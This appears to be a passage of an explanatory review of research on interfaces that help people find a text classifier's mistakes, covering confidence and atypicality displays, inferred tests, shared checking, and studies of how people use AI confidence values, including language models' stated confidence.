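The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.21 and 0.24 failures per ten checks for the two slopes, so their difference of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.32. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. This calculation is rough because the published slopes are rounded and the same people took part in both conditions. Both slopes are below the average of 1.5 wrong labels in ten random messages, possibly because people who check many messages read each one less carefully.

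### Whether confidence beat the other two displays

The papers compare each display only with the control. This shows that people did better with the displays than with the control, but a designer choosing among the three also needs to know how they compare with one another.

The published averages and test statistic are enough for an estimate. Together they imply that the number of failures found varied between sessions with the same version by a standard deviation of about 5. With about 47.5 sessions per version, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

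√(2 × 5.03² / 47.5) = 1.03 failures

The next table uses this value. The third column gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Comparison | Difference in failures found | 95% interval | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and control | 5.7 | 3.7 to 7.7 | below .001 |
| Confidence and atypicality | 1.9 | −0.1 to 3.9 | .07 |
| Confidence and relevant-word count | 2.2 | 0.2 to 4.2 | .03 |
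| Atypicality and relevant-word count | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | .77 |

Showing confidence probably did help people find more failures than the other two displays did, but the evidence is not strong. Because there are three comparisons between displays, the significance threshold should be lowered from the usual .05 to about .017, and neither of confidence's leads over the other displays meets it. The results for atypicality and the relevant-word count are indistinguishable.

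The estimate may be too cautious. The published statistics indicate that the researchers analysed about 190 sessions as if each came from a different person. Some people are much better than others at spotting mistakes, and this variation makes the differences between versions look less certain than they are. Comparing each participant only with themselves would remove the variation between people, but this requires the individual results.

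Groce and colleagues note that the three methods ranked in the same order with users as in most of the automated tests, which involved no users. They take this as a sign that cheap automated tests can predict which methods will work best for people. Second and third place were practically tied, so the agreement is mainly that confidence came first both times. That is encouraging, but more than three methods would have to be compared to establish that the automated tests are a good guide.

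### How helpful and successful participants felt

Participants rated each version's helpfulness out of 7 and their own success out of 21. The success rating came from the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that also asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration. People answer each question on a line divided into 20 intervals.

| Version | Helpfulness (of 7) | Perceived success (of 21) | Failures found (of 30) |
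|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.3 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| Atypicality | 5.0 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Relevant-word count | 4.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Control | 2.9 | 11.4 | 6.5 |

Participants rated all three displays significantly higher than the control, both for helpfulness and for how successful they felt. The versions they rated more helpful were also the ones with which they found more failures. But they felt most successful with the relevant-word count, even though they found fewer failures with it than with the other two displays.

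This reversal could easily be chance. The word count led confidence by 0.6 points in perceived success, and the method used above for failures gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for such a difference. For the comparisons with the control, the method gives p-values very close to the published ones, which suggests that it works. It is safer to conclude that participants felt about equally successful with all three displays, even though they found two more failures with the confidence display than with the others.

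Participants' ratings of their own success also differed much less than their actual success. They found 47% fewer failures with the control than with confidence, but rated their success only 15% lower on average. They probably had little basis for a better estimate, since they couldn't know how many mistakes they had missed.

The helpfulness ratings have a different weakness. Every participant used all four versions and could see that one lacked the features meant to help. Participants would probably have rated that version low even if they had no idea whether the features worked.

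The ratings still matter for whether people would use such a display. Kulesza and colleagues relate them to the attention investment model, a theory that people put effort into a tool when they expect the benefits to be worth it. The high ratings suggest that people can see a benefit, but the experiment did not test whether they would check a classifier's labels without a researcher asking them to. The researchers published only the success rating from the NASA-TLX, so readers cannot tell whether any of the displays made the work more tiring or frustrating.

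### Bug 20635

Kulesza and colleagues looked closely at Bug 20635, their name for the short post about a missionary aviation organisation that the classifier had confidently mislabelled as Computers. They describe it as one of the five failures participants found least often.

| Display | Priority of the message (0 to 1) | Found it | Did not find it | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.14 | 9 | 15 | 38% |
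| Atypicality | 0.58 | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| Relevant-word count | 1.00 | 19 | 4 | 83% |

The results are consistent with how each display prioritized messages. A participant who sorted by relevant words would see this message at or near the top, with a 0 beside it. In the confidence display, the same message had a pale square and a pie chart mostly filled by one slice, so participants had little reason to check it.

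This example shows that a word count can help people find a mistake the classifier made confidently and the other two displays rank lower, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers chose it after seeing the results, from about 120 wrong labels in the four test sets. With that many, a few would probably show a large gap between displays by chance. The other four of the five hardest failures were also short messages that required special knowledge, so they would have been a natural further test, but the researchers did not publish how many people found each of them with each display.

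The numbers are also puzzling. They add up to 72, but only 48 people took part, and each should have seen the message at most once. About a quarter of them would have seen it in the control version, leaving around 36 for the three displays, half the published total. The mistake is listed among the five that people found least often, which is hard to reconcile with 39 of the 72 (54%) finding it, since participants using the displays found only 36% of wrong labels on average. Neither paper explains these discrepancies. The table may count something other than one judgement per participant, and until someone clarifies this, the case is better treated as an illustration than as a result.

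The wider claim, that atypicality and word counts are better at revealing surprise failures, comes from the tests without users. The researchers state it as a general finding of the project in their closing report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, but Groce and colleagues write that surprise failures were too rare in test sets of a reasonable size for them to confirm the advantage statistically with users.

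### What the comparison with the control leaves open

The control had neither a display nor inferred tests, so the gain of 3.5 to 5.7 failures is the combined effect of both. Inferred tests could have contributed because the program might itself reject a wrong label similar to one the user had rejected, and because its copied approvals might let the user skip some messages and spend the time on others.

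The display combines a ranking by confidence with pie charts, and people might do just as well with the ranking alone. To find out, researchers would need more versions, such as one with only the ranking and one with only inferred tests.

Inferred tests are less of a problem when comparing the three displays, because all three versions had them. But each score was shown with a different picture, so the confidence display's lead might be partly due to its pie chart, which can hint at the right topic in a way that a fishbowl can't.

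Balancing the order of the four versions does not remove every effect of having each participant use them all. A participant who had already used the word count might have learned that short, vague messages often have wrong labels, and then looked for such messages in the control version. This would raise the control's score and make the displays seem less useful than they are. The published results combine all the orders, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

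In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* (2011), Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues mainly tested whether people find more mistakes when they can see marks made by others. All 48 students used the confidence display with inferred tests and had ten minutes per session. In the sessions without other people's marks, participants themselves found an average of 11.1 of the about 28 wrong labels in each set. The average rose to 12.7 when the researchers also counted those that the program's inferred tests identified.

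These numbers are close to the 12.2 of the first experiment, which suggests that people can generally expect to find around 40% of the mistakes under these conditions. They do not confirm the gain over the control, because the follow-up had no version without the display. The inferred tests directly contributed roughly 1.6 failures, less than a third of the 5.7 by which confidence beat the control. This estimate does not include the benefit of any time the tests saved participants.

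The follow-up also suggests that people benefit from a ranking mainly if they use it to decide what to read. The list started in date order, and participants could sort it by priority. Shinsel and colleagues compared participants who kept it sorted by priority for longer than the median time (4 minutes and 55 seconds) with those who did so for less. When working alone, those who sorted for longer found many more mistakes than the others did, and about as many as the others found when they could also see one other person's marks. Participants chose whether to sort, so part of the difference may be that more careful people did so. Still, it seems worth testing a version that sorts the list by priority from the start.

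Showing other people's marks greatly increased the total number of mistakes identified, from 12.7 with no marks to 17.0 with the marks of one earlier user, 21.8 with six and 24.1 with eleven. Most of the mistakes that one person misses in ten minutes can therefore be recognised, since someone else finds them in the same amount of time.

The earlier users were participants in the first experiment. The researchers started with the work of twelve of them but excluded one, who had done almost three times as well as everyone else, because including that person's work would have left the new participants little to find. Individual results therefore varied widely around the average of about 12 failures per session.

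### The participants and the task

Groce and colleagues list several further limits. Most participants were students at one university, who may not represent other users. The participants also would not have sorted newsgroup messages on their own. People might try harder with their own email, where a mistake could have consequences for them, or they might be less patient when no researcher is watching.

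The age of the messages and the subjectivity of their topics probably lowered every detection rate, but they do not explain why participants found more mistakes with the displays. References from 1994, for example, would make messages harder to judge in all four versions. The main risk is for particular messages, because someone who has never heard of an organisation may be unable to tell that a post about it belongs under Religion, whichever display brings up the post.

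The experiment also tested only one level of classifier accuracy. With 30 failures among 200 messages, even someone reading at random finds one fairly often. A classifier with 98% accuracy would leave only four, and a person checking 55 messages without a ranking might see just one of them. The displays could be more valuable then, since the confidence ranking remained effective for very accurate classifiers in the tests without users. But people who keep finding that suspicious messages have correct labels may stop following the suggestions. The experiment provides no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

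### Combining the scores

The researchers proposed combining the scores but did not test the idea or specify exactly how to do it. The choice of method matters, as Bug 20635 shows. The equal-weight average of its three priorities is 0.57. If many ambiguous messages score higher than that, the combined ranking would push this failure down the list and lose the advantage of the word count. Ranking by the highest of the three scores would keep the message at the top.

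That rule also moves up every correctly labelled message that is merely short or unusual, and each one uses up one of the roughly 55 checks that people manage in ten minutes. Since people found the most failures overall with the confidence display, a combined list might help them catch more surprise failures but fewer mistakes in total. A designer would also have to decide what to draw in the square, because users could not tell from a single combined number whether a message was ambiguous, unfamiliar or short of useful words.

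## Extending one check to similar messages

People checked about 55 messages in ten minutes with or without a display. A program can also help by applying each check to several messages. The prototype from the 2011 experiment, WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning"), did this with inferred tests, which copy the user's marks to similar messages.

### How the program copies a mark

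1. The user marks a message's label.
2. The program takes every unchecked message with the same label and calculates its cosine similarity to the message the user marked.
3. It copies the mark to each message with a similarity above 0.05. Copied marks are grey, so users can tell them from their own.
4. It updates a coverage bar, which shows how many labels the user or the program has marked right and how many wrong.

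Users can review and change any copied mark, and most participants started out doing so. The classifier never retrains on copied marks.

Groce and colleagues explain the reasoning with an example of ten messages. Nine are very similar and have label A, while the tenth is different and has label B. If a user approves one of the nine, the classifier probably labelled the other eight for the same reasons, so coverage is 90%. Approving only the tenth gives 10% coverage. The labels must match because a mistake in applying label B is weak evidence about similar messages with label A.

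The researchers chose a low threshold, 0.05, in pilot tests. In the simplest version of cosine similarity, two messages of 19 different words each pass if they share a single word, because 1/19 is about 0.053. The prototype probably gave common words less weight than this, since otherwise 55 marks would have covered nearly the whole batch.

Copying one check to similar items has a firmer basis in spreadsheets, where the idea originated, because many cells can run the same formula, whereas two messages with some words in common may have the same label for different reasons. *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* (Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues, 2002) describes a gradebook that calculates every student's course grade with one formula. In one version of the system, approving one grade counts toward testing the whole column. If the formula has two branches, the column stays partly tested until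 the user also approves a grade from the other branch, so two checks can cover 500 students.

Groce and colleagues found some support for treating similar messages alike. They added misclassified messages, with correct labels, to the training data and retrained the classifier. Messages similar to the added ones were about twice as likely as random messages to change from a wrong label to the right one. This suggests that similar failures often have a common cause, but it does not show that a message similar to a failure is usually a failure too.

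### How many labels 55 checks covered

With the three displays, participants marked an average of 55 of the 200 labels in ten minutes, and the program copied marks to another 62, for a total of 117. Two participants reached all 200. The researchers later applied the participants' marks to all 1,448 messages from the same newsgroups and dates, without any more users. The program copied an average of 568 marks, for a total of 623.

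Kulesza and colleagues describe this as a tenfold return on the user's effort, compared with twofold in the experiment. The increase comes from the size of the collection, since copied marks reached a similar share of the unchecked messages in both cases (43% in the experiment and 41% in the larger set). The researchers did not report how accurate the copied marks were in the larger set.

A user can also reach high coverage without finding many failures. When Shinsel and colleagues had people work alone, those who spent more time with the list sorted by priority found more mistakes but reached lower coverage. The researchers attribute the lower coverage to how unusual high-priority messages tend to be, which leaves few others similar enough to receive a copy of the mark. Marking typical messages would fill the coverage bar faster, but the classifier usually gets those right.

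The bar was also meant to warn users when their earlier checks no longer applied. Coverage falls if new messages are unlike the checked ones or if retraining changes the labels. The experiment tested only a user's initial assessment of a classifier, so it provides no evidence on whether this warning works.

### How accurate the marks were

| Mark | Entered by participants, per session | Agreement with the answer key | Copied by the program, per session |
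|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.0 | 94% | 46.4 |
| Maybe right | 7.1 | 81% | 8.5 |
| Wrong | 2.4 | 77% | 4.7 |
| Maybe wrong | 2.7 | 43% | 2.2 |

"Right" marks copied to similar messages agreed with the answer key 92% of the time, but copied "wrong" marks agreed only 19% of the time. Neither paper compares these figures with random marking. Because the classifier was 85% accurate, random "right" marks would agree with the key 85% of the time and random "wrong" marks 15%. Copied "right" marks were therefore 7 percentage points better than chance, and copied "wrong" marks were 4 points better.

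A fairer baseline would include only the 145 messages that participants had not checked, since only those could receive copied marks. About 16 of them still had wrong labels, so random approvals would be correct about 89% of the time and random rejections about 11%. By this rough estimate, copied approvals were only 3 percentage points better than chance and copied rejections 8 points better.

Kulesza and colleagues point out that copied approvals were exactly as accurate as the participants' own, counting firm and tentative ones together. But participants judged a harder set of messages. About a quarter of the labels they checked were wrong, so approving everything would have given 75% agreement, and their judgement raised this to 92%. The equivalent starting figure for the program's copied approvals was about 89%.

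The program copied about seven "wrong" marks per session, and five or six of them were false alarms. The researchers consider this a minor problem because a copied mark only prompts the user to look at a message. Still, 19% of the messages with a copied mark were failures, slightly lower than the roughly 25% among messages participants chose to check themselves.

The program also copied "maybe wrong" marks to similar messages, though people probably meant them only as reminders to themselves. The designers had considered a separate way to make notes but decided it was unnecessary. Adding a reminder mark that the program doesn't copy would fix this problem, but copied rejections would still be unreliable, because copies of firm "wrong" marks were just as inaccurate as copies of "maybe wrong" marks.

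The larger problem is probably that most labels are right. Suppose that messages similar to a known failure are twice as likely to be mislabeled, at 22% instead of 11%. Almost four in five copied rejections would still reject a correct label. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a "smaller threshold" for rejections, presumably meaning that messages should have to be more alike before a rejection is copied, since a lower similarity threshold would produce even more copies.

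Similarity to a known failure may be more useful for deciding what to check next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that groups items by similarity and by the classifier's confidence. A person checks items from different groups, and the method uses the answers to choose where to look for other mistakes the classifier made with high confidence. It marks only items that a person has checked.

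A search for confident mistakes still needs a good measure of success. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) examined a method for finding confident mistakes that were similar to as many other items as possible, especially items with high confidence. On four data sets, checking the most uncertain items did better, even by that method's own measure.

### Whether users can skip messages marked right

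Kulesza and colleagues conclude that users looking for failures could "safely skip" copied approvals. There were 55 of these per session and 8% were wrong, so skipping them would leave about four failures unread. That is around 15% of the 30 in the batch, and a quarter of the 16 that participants had not judged. A user who skipped 55 unchecked messages at random would miss about six failures, roughly two more.

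Participants also approved about three wrong labels themselves. In total, about seven failures were marked "right" at the end of a session. Someone who then judged all the remaining messages perfectly would catch at most about 23 of the 30 failures.

Whether that is safe depends on the work. The researchers give the example of an ethnographer who uses a classifier to categorise interview transcripts, and whose results could be invalid if it makes mistakes. Four hidden errors could matter in that work, particularly if they are all of one kind. Copying a check to similar messages is likely to hide surprise failures that resemble correctly labelled messages. In the earlier fictitious example, the classifier confidently labelled a karting post Motorcycles. If a user approved a 25-word motorcycle post that also contained "helmet", the cosine between the two posts would be 0.1, and the program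 would mark the karting post as correct too.

A mistake also does more damage when it affects many labels at once. *cVIL* (2024) tested a tool that groups items by class and lets people label them in batches. Median accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 96.05% for a version that focused on individual items. But one of the 16 participants accidentally chose the wrong class for a batch, which sharply reduced that person's accuracy.

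*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a newer method that limits how many errors remain when people skip checking some items. The user chooses a maximum error rate and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), an expert first labels a small number of items, which the method uses to set an uncertainty threshold. The expert then labels every item above the threshold, and the rest keep the AI's labels. With both settings at 5%, a batch of 200 would have at least a 95% chance of containing no more than 10 wrong labels.

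This guarantee depends on the expert's labels being correct, but 8% of the participants' approvals in the newsgroup experiment were wrong. It may also save little work on small batches. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, someone must check about 60 random items and find no mistakes. That is more than most participants checked in a whole session.

### Sharing the checking among several people

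People can also cover more messages by seeing one another's marks. Shinsel and colleagues were interested in small groups that share a classifier, such as coworkers with the same spam filter. In their follow-up experiment, participants worked alone or saw the marks of one, six or eleven earlier users. The one earlier user was the median performer of the eleven, and the group of six included both good and poor checkers. A check mark or cross showed what the earlier users had decided. If they disagreed, both appeared, with the more common one larger.

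| Earlier users | Failures the participant found | Failures nobody identified | Labels the earlier users had marked | Their agreement with the answer key | Failures they marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 15.8 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 26% | 88% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 72% | 91% | 8.2 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 4.1 | 80% | 94% | 6.9 |

The benefit per person fell quickly. The first helper found 4.3 failures in ten minutes. The next five helpers added about one each, and the last five about half of one each, because they kept finding the same mistakes. Larger groups still found more surprise failures.

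Six helpers wrongly approved more failures than eleven did. The researchers attribute this to the six checking many messages but seldom the same ones, which often left no majority to overrule a mistake. With eleven helpers, more people checked each message.

The totals may overstate how clearly the group's marks pointed to failures. The eleven helpers identified 22.5 failures and marked 6.9 as right, which adds up to more than the roughly 28 in each set. The figures for six helpers also add up to more than that. Some failures must therefore have been counted as both identified and marked right, probably because a minority rejected a label that the majority approved. In that case, a participant would have seen a large check mark beside a small cross.

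Participants found about as many failures themselves in every condition, so they did not leave the work to others. But 49% of their checks with one helper, and 87% with eleven, were on messages that already had a mark. Shinsel and colleagues interpret this overlap as people verifying the group's work, and its growth as a drawback of trusting a larger group. Much of the growth would occur by chance, because a randomly chosen message would already have a mark 26% of the time with one helper and 80% of the time with eleven. The 49% overlap with one helper may reflect deliberate verification or two people following the same priority ranking.

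Average frustration fell from 7.4 out of 21 when participants worked alone to 5.3 with eleven helpers. This is weak evidence of a benefit. The separate comparisons for six and eleven helpers were significant, but the overall test across the four conditions was not (p = .122).

To reduce duplicated work, the researchers suggest prioritizing messages on which earlier users disagree and moving those with strong agreement down the list, but they did not test this. This ordering would direct people to the split decisions hidden under large check marks, but it would make a wrong label that everyone had approved even harder to find.

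## Confidence values in later experiments

In the 2011 experiment, participants found nearly twice as many wrong labels with the confidence pie chart as with the control, largely because they checked different messages. Most later experiments instead show participants a fixed series of items, each with the program's answer and its confidence, and require a decision on every one. In this design, confidence can affect whether participants accept an answer, but not which items they read.

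### When a confidence value can improve a joint decision

Suppose a classifier labels 200 messages. It is confident about 150 and gets 95% of those right. It is unsure about the other 50 and gets 55% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 85%, so 30 labels are wrong, and 22 or 23 of those are among the 50 uncertain messages.

A user who is right 80% of the time on every kind of message is less accurate than this classifier. The two can still do better together than either does alone if the user takes over the right messages:

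| Who labels the messages | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier labels everything | 85% |
| The user labels everything | 80% |
| The user takes over a random quarter | 84% |
| The user takes over the uncertain quarter and is 80% right there | 91% |
| The user takes over the uncertain quarter and is 55% right there | 85% |
| The user takes over the uncertain quarter and is always right there | 96% |

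The gain in accuracy is s × (h − c), where s is the share of messages the user takes over, h is the user's accuracy on those messages and c is the classifier's accuracy on them. The user's accuracy on the other messages makes no difference. If the messages that are hard for the classifier are also hard for the user, the user adds nothing, however well calibrated the confidence values are. Even a perfect user cannot raise accuracy above 96% this way, because nobody checks the messages with the seven or eight surprise failures.

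Some real classifiers separate easy from hard items about this well. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a program that labels peer reviews as written by a person, written by AI or refined with a language model. The program's average confidence is 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. If it labels only the reviews on which its confidence is at least 0.80, it covers 79% of all reviews and labels 94.7% of those correctly. The tests involved no users, so they do not show whether a person would do better than the program on the remaining 21%.

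In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a language model search the web and judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those 280 and the model's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

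The formula gives the same gain, since 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) is about 1.6 percentage points. This is much less than the 6 points in the fictitious example, because the model was unsure about fewer sentences and people were only 11 points better than the model on them. The researchers also picked a threshold that worked well on these sentences, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

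In this test, people worked without seeing the model's answers, and a fixed rule determined whether the person's answer or the model's counted. Someone who sees the model's label and confidence value has to apply such a rule without help.

### Trust and accuracy in two experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people do this, using census data rather than text. The 72 participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own guess and a model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how often it was correct on similar people (for example, 8 times out of 10). Everyone judged 40 cases, spread evenly over five levels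 of confidence from 50–60% to 90–100%.

Participants who saw the model's confidence trusted the model more when its confidence was higher. When confidence was above 80%, they chose the model's answer significantly more often than participants who could not see the confidence values. When it was below 60%, they seemed to choose the model's answer slightly less often than that group. Participants who could not see the values relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

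This selective trust did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants who rejected an uncertain answer had no better answer to replace it. When the model's confidence was high, they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

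The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model and telling them it was hidden, but this made no significant difference. The comparison had only 36 people on each side, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy. It still shows that a display can calibrate people's trust in a model without improving their decisions.

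*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw a classifier's label and confidence were more accurate than either the classifier or people working alone. Participants decided whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, with about 100 people using each version of the program. The classifier was 84% accurate, people working alone averaged 82%, and people who saw the label and confidence averaged 89%.

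The joint-decision formula roughly accounts for this result. The classifier made one mistake on the 25 reviews with the highest confidence and seven on the other 25. Someone who accepted every label in the first group and judged the second group with 82% accuracy would average 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 89% accuracy. The match could be a coincidence, since participants may not have divided the reviews this way. The researchers coded 409 comments from all their tasks, and only 90 mentioned using the confidence value. Of those, 24 described a cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%, above which the person tended to accept the label.

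No version showed the label without the confidence value, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from confidence. Seeing any second opinion might have helped. Two other studies, on film genres and medical topics, tested confidence bars alone and with highlighted sentences.

The same experiment supports the point about shared mistakes. Relative to people working alone, showing the label and confidence raised accuracy by 20% on law school admission questions but by only about 2% on book reviews. Few of the book reviews were both difficult for people and labeled correctly by the classifier, so it had few chances to help.

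Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations. In one version, the program highlighted the words that most supported its label. Average accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%, not significantly different from the 89% with confidence alone. Highlighting made participants more inclined to accept the label whether or not it was correct, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The same happened with the admission questions, which came with written explanations. On the book reviews, however, highlighting raised accuracy by about 5% when the label was wrong.

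Here too, participants' opinions of the program's help did not match their accuracy. For the beer reviews, 57% rated the help as useful when the program showed only the label and confidence. With highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had chosen, 70% did, but accuracy did not significantly improve.

Unlike users of a real classifier, these participants learned after every review whether their decision was right, so they could work out how far to trust the confidence values. They also earned a bonus for beating 90% accuracy, which the classifier could not do alone.

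### When confidence is too high or too low

Both of these experiments used well-calibrated confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when confidence is poorly calibrated. Participants looked at photos of New York, Chicago or San Francisco, guessed the city, saw an AI's answer and confidence, then made a final choice. The AI was always 70% accurate. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with 42 people in each. The researchers asked participants about the AI's calibration after ten practice photos, then gave them 30 more.

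Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described the AI's confidence correctly. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%. Most participants thought the confidence was about right.

| AI's average confidence | Misuse rate (relying on wrong advice) | Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | Accuracy gained from the AI's advice |
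|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Confidence values that were too high led to more overreliance, and values that were too low led to more underreliance. An error of 10 points in either direction lowered participants' accuracy by around 5 points, or about one and a half photos out of 30.

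In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. Their results hardly improved. People who knew that the AI was overconfident relied on wrong advice less (32% on the misuse measure instead of 41%) but rejected more of its right advice (80% on the disuse measure instead of 73%). They gained 8.0 points of accuracy instead of 7.2, which was not a significant difference. They also came to distrust the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before.

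Ten practice items may be too few. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge in each of 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, with feedback after each judgement. The AI supposedly counted coloured dots, but the colours were equally common, so only its confidence gave any clue to whether it was right. Half of its answers were wrong. With an overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers during the first ten rounds and 19% during the last ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, almost the same as with well-calibrated confidence (86%).

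The researchers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the confidence shown and v is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so a typical participant expected the AI to be right 65% of the time when it showed 50% confidence and 89% of the time when it showed 90%. After each answer, b and w shift in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. To adjust to an overconfident AI, a person mainly needs a lower b.

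A reversed scale, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants using it still had an accuracy of 60% or lower, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

This is encouraging for people who use the same program for a long time, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The confidence values separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time, and the feedback was always accurate. Someone checking a text classifier has only their own judgement as feedback, so if they accept a wrong label, they will count it as evidence that the classifier deserves its confidence.

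Miscalibration also matters less when people use confidence only to decide which messages to check first. If every value is 10 points too high, the messages stay in the same order. The harm in the photo experiments came from people treating the number itself as a reason to accept or reject an answer.

### Low-confidence words in speech transcripts

Most words in an automatic transcript are right, so highlighting the words with low confidence might help readers find the errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this with 36 native German speakers in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). Each participant corrected three transcripts of three-minute recordings, in which about 6% of the words were wrong.

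One version of the editor had no highlighting. Another underlined about 4% of the words with a wavy red line, using a threshold that balanced missed errors against false alarms. A third underlined every word with a confidence below 0.99, which came to 13–21% of the text. Participants removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors respectively, and these differences were not significant.

The experiment could not show whether highlighting saves time. Participants edited while the audio played and could not replay it, so everyone spent about the same amount of time on each transcript. When the researchers write that highlighting did not improve "efficiency", they mean the share of errors corrected and participants' own ratings.

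With the balanced threshold, the odds that participants edited an error were 2.6 times higher if it was underlined. Underlining did not increase the total number of corrections, so participants may have overlooked more of the errors that were not underlined. The underlined errors may also have been easier to notice anyway. With the high threshold, underlining made no significant difference.

Participants also did not find the feature particularly helpful. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), the balanced version averaged 4.1 and the high-threshold version 3.3. Of the sixteen people who commented on the highlighting, ten called it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

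The researchers explain these results with a separate analysis of nine speech recognition systems on 90 English recordings. Right and wrong words often had similar confidence, and wrong words were rare. Even with the best confidence threshold for each transcript, only 41–55% of flagged words were errors, and 36–64% of errors were flagged, depending on the system.

Because wrong words are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught errors. As a rough example, suppose a 466-word transcript has 37 wrong words, about the average for Whisper, the system used in the experiment. If the threshold flags 20 of these and just 5% of the 429 correct words, it produces 21 false alarms. Just over half of the underlined words would then be correct, and 17 errors would not be underlined. Confidence values also cannot mark a word that the system left out.

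The pie charts may have succeeded because they helped people choose what to read, whereas people correcting transcripts heard every word regardless of what the program underlined. The result might be different if people had time to review only a few passages.

### How language models produce confidence values

A language model can also classify text if the user gives it a message and a list of labels and asks it to choose one. The two common ways to get a confidence value for its answer can give very different values.

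The first uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, each of which is a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single token such as "positive", its probability serves as the confidence. For longer answers, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculated the uncertainty of each word as

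uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.24. This value reflects how likely the model was to write that particular word. A low probability may mean that the fact is doubtful, or only that another wording would have worked just as well.

The second method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) gave a model a political advertisement and the tone it had previously assigned, then asked for the probability that this tone was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. Other researchers ask for a word such as "high" or a phrase such as "almost certain". The reply is ordinary generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

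*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the confidence models stated with the confidence calculated from their token probabilities, using difficult questions with ten possible answers. Several small models got 16–29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token-based confidence, which was also too high.

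The form of the question also affects the confidence a model reports. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% when it gave a number. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) likewise found that calibration generally got worse when models gave a bare probability. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were usually better calibrated than those that did not.

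Stated confidence can still help sort labels into groups. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models labelled 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests and rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. At most 5% of the high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference labels. Only two models used the medium rating, and 33% of one model's medium-confidence labels and 100% of the other's disagreed with the reference. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more like a third. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but no more often than chance when it rated its confidence 2 or 3.

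Users can pick out a group of doubtful labels to check with a three-level or five-level scale of this kind, but they cannot use it to rank the labels within each group. If the model gives nearly every label the top rating, the scale gives users little help in deciding which labels to check.

### What users do with a language model's confidence

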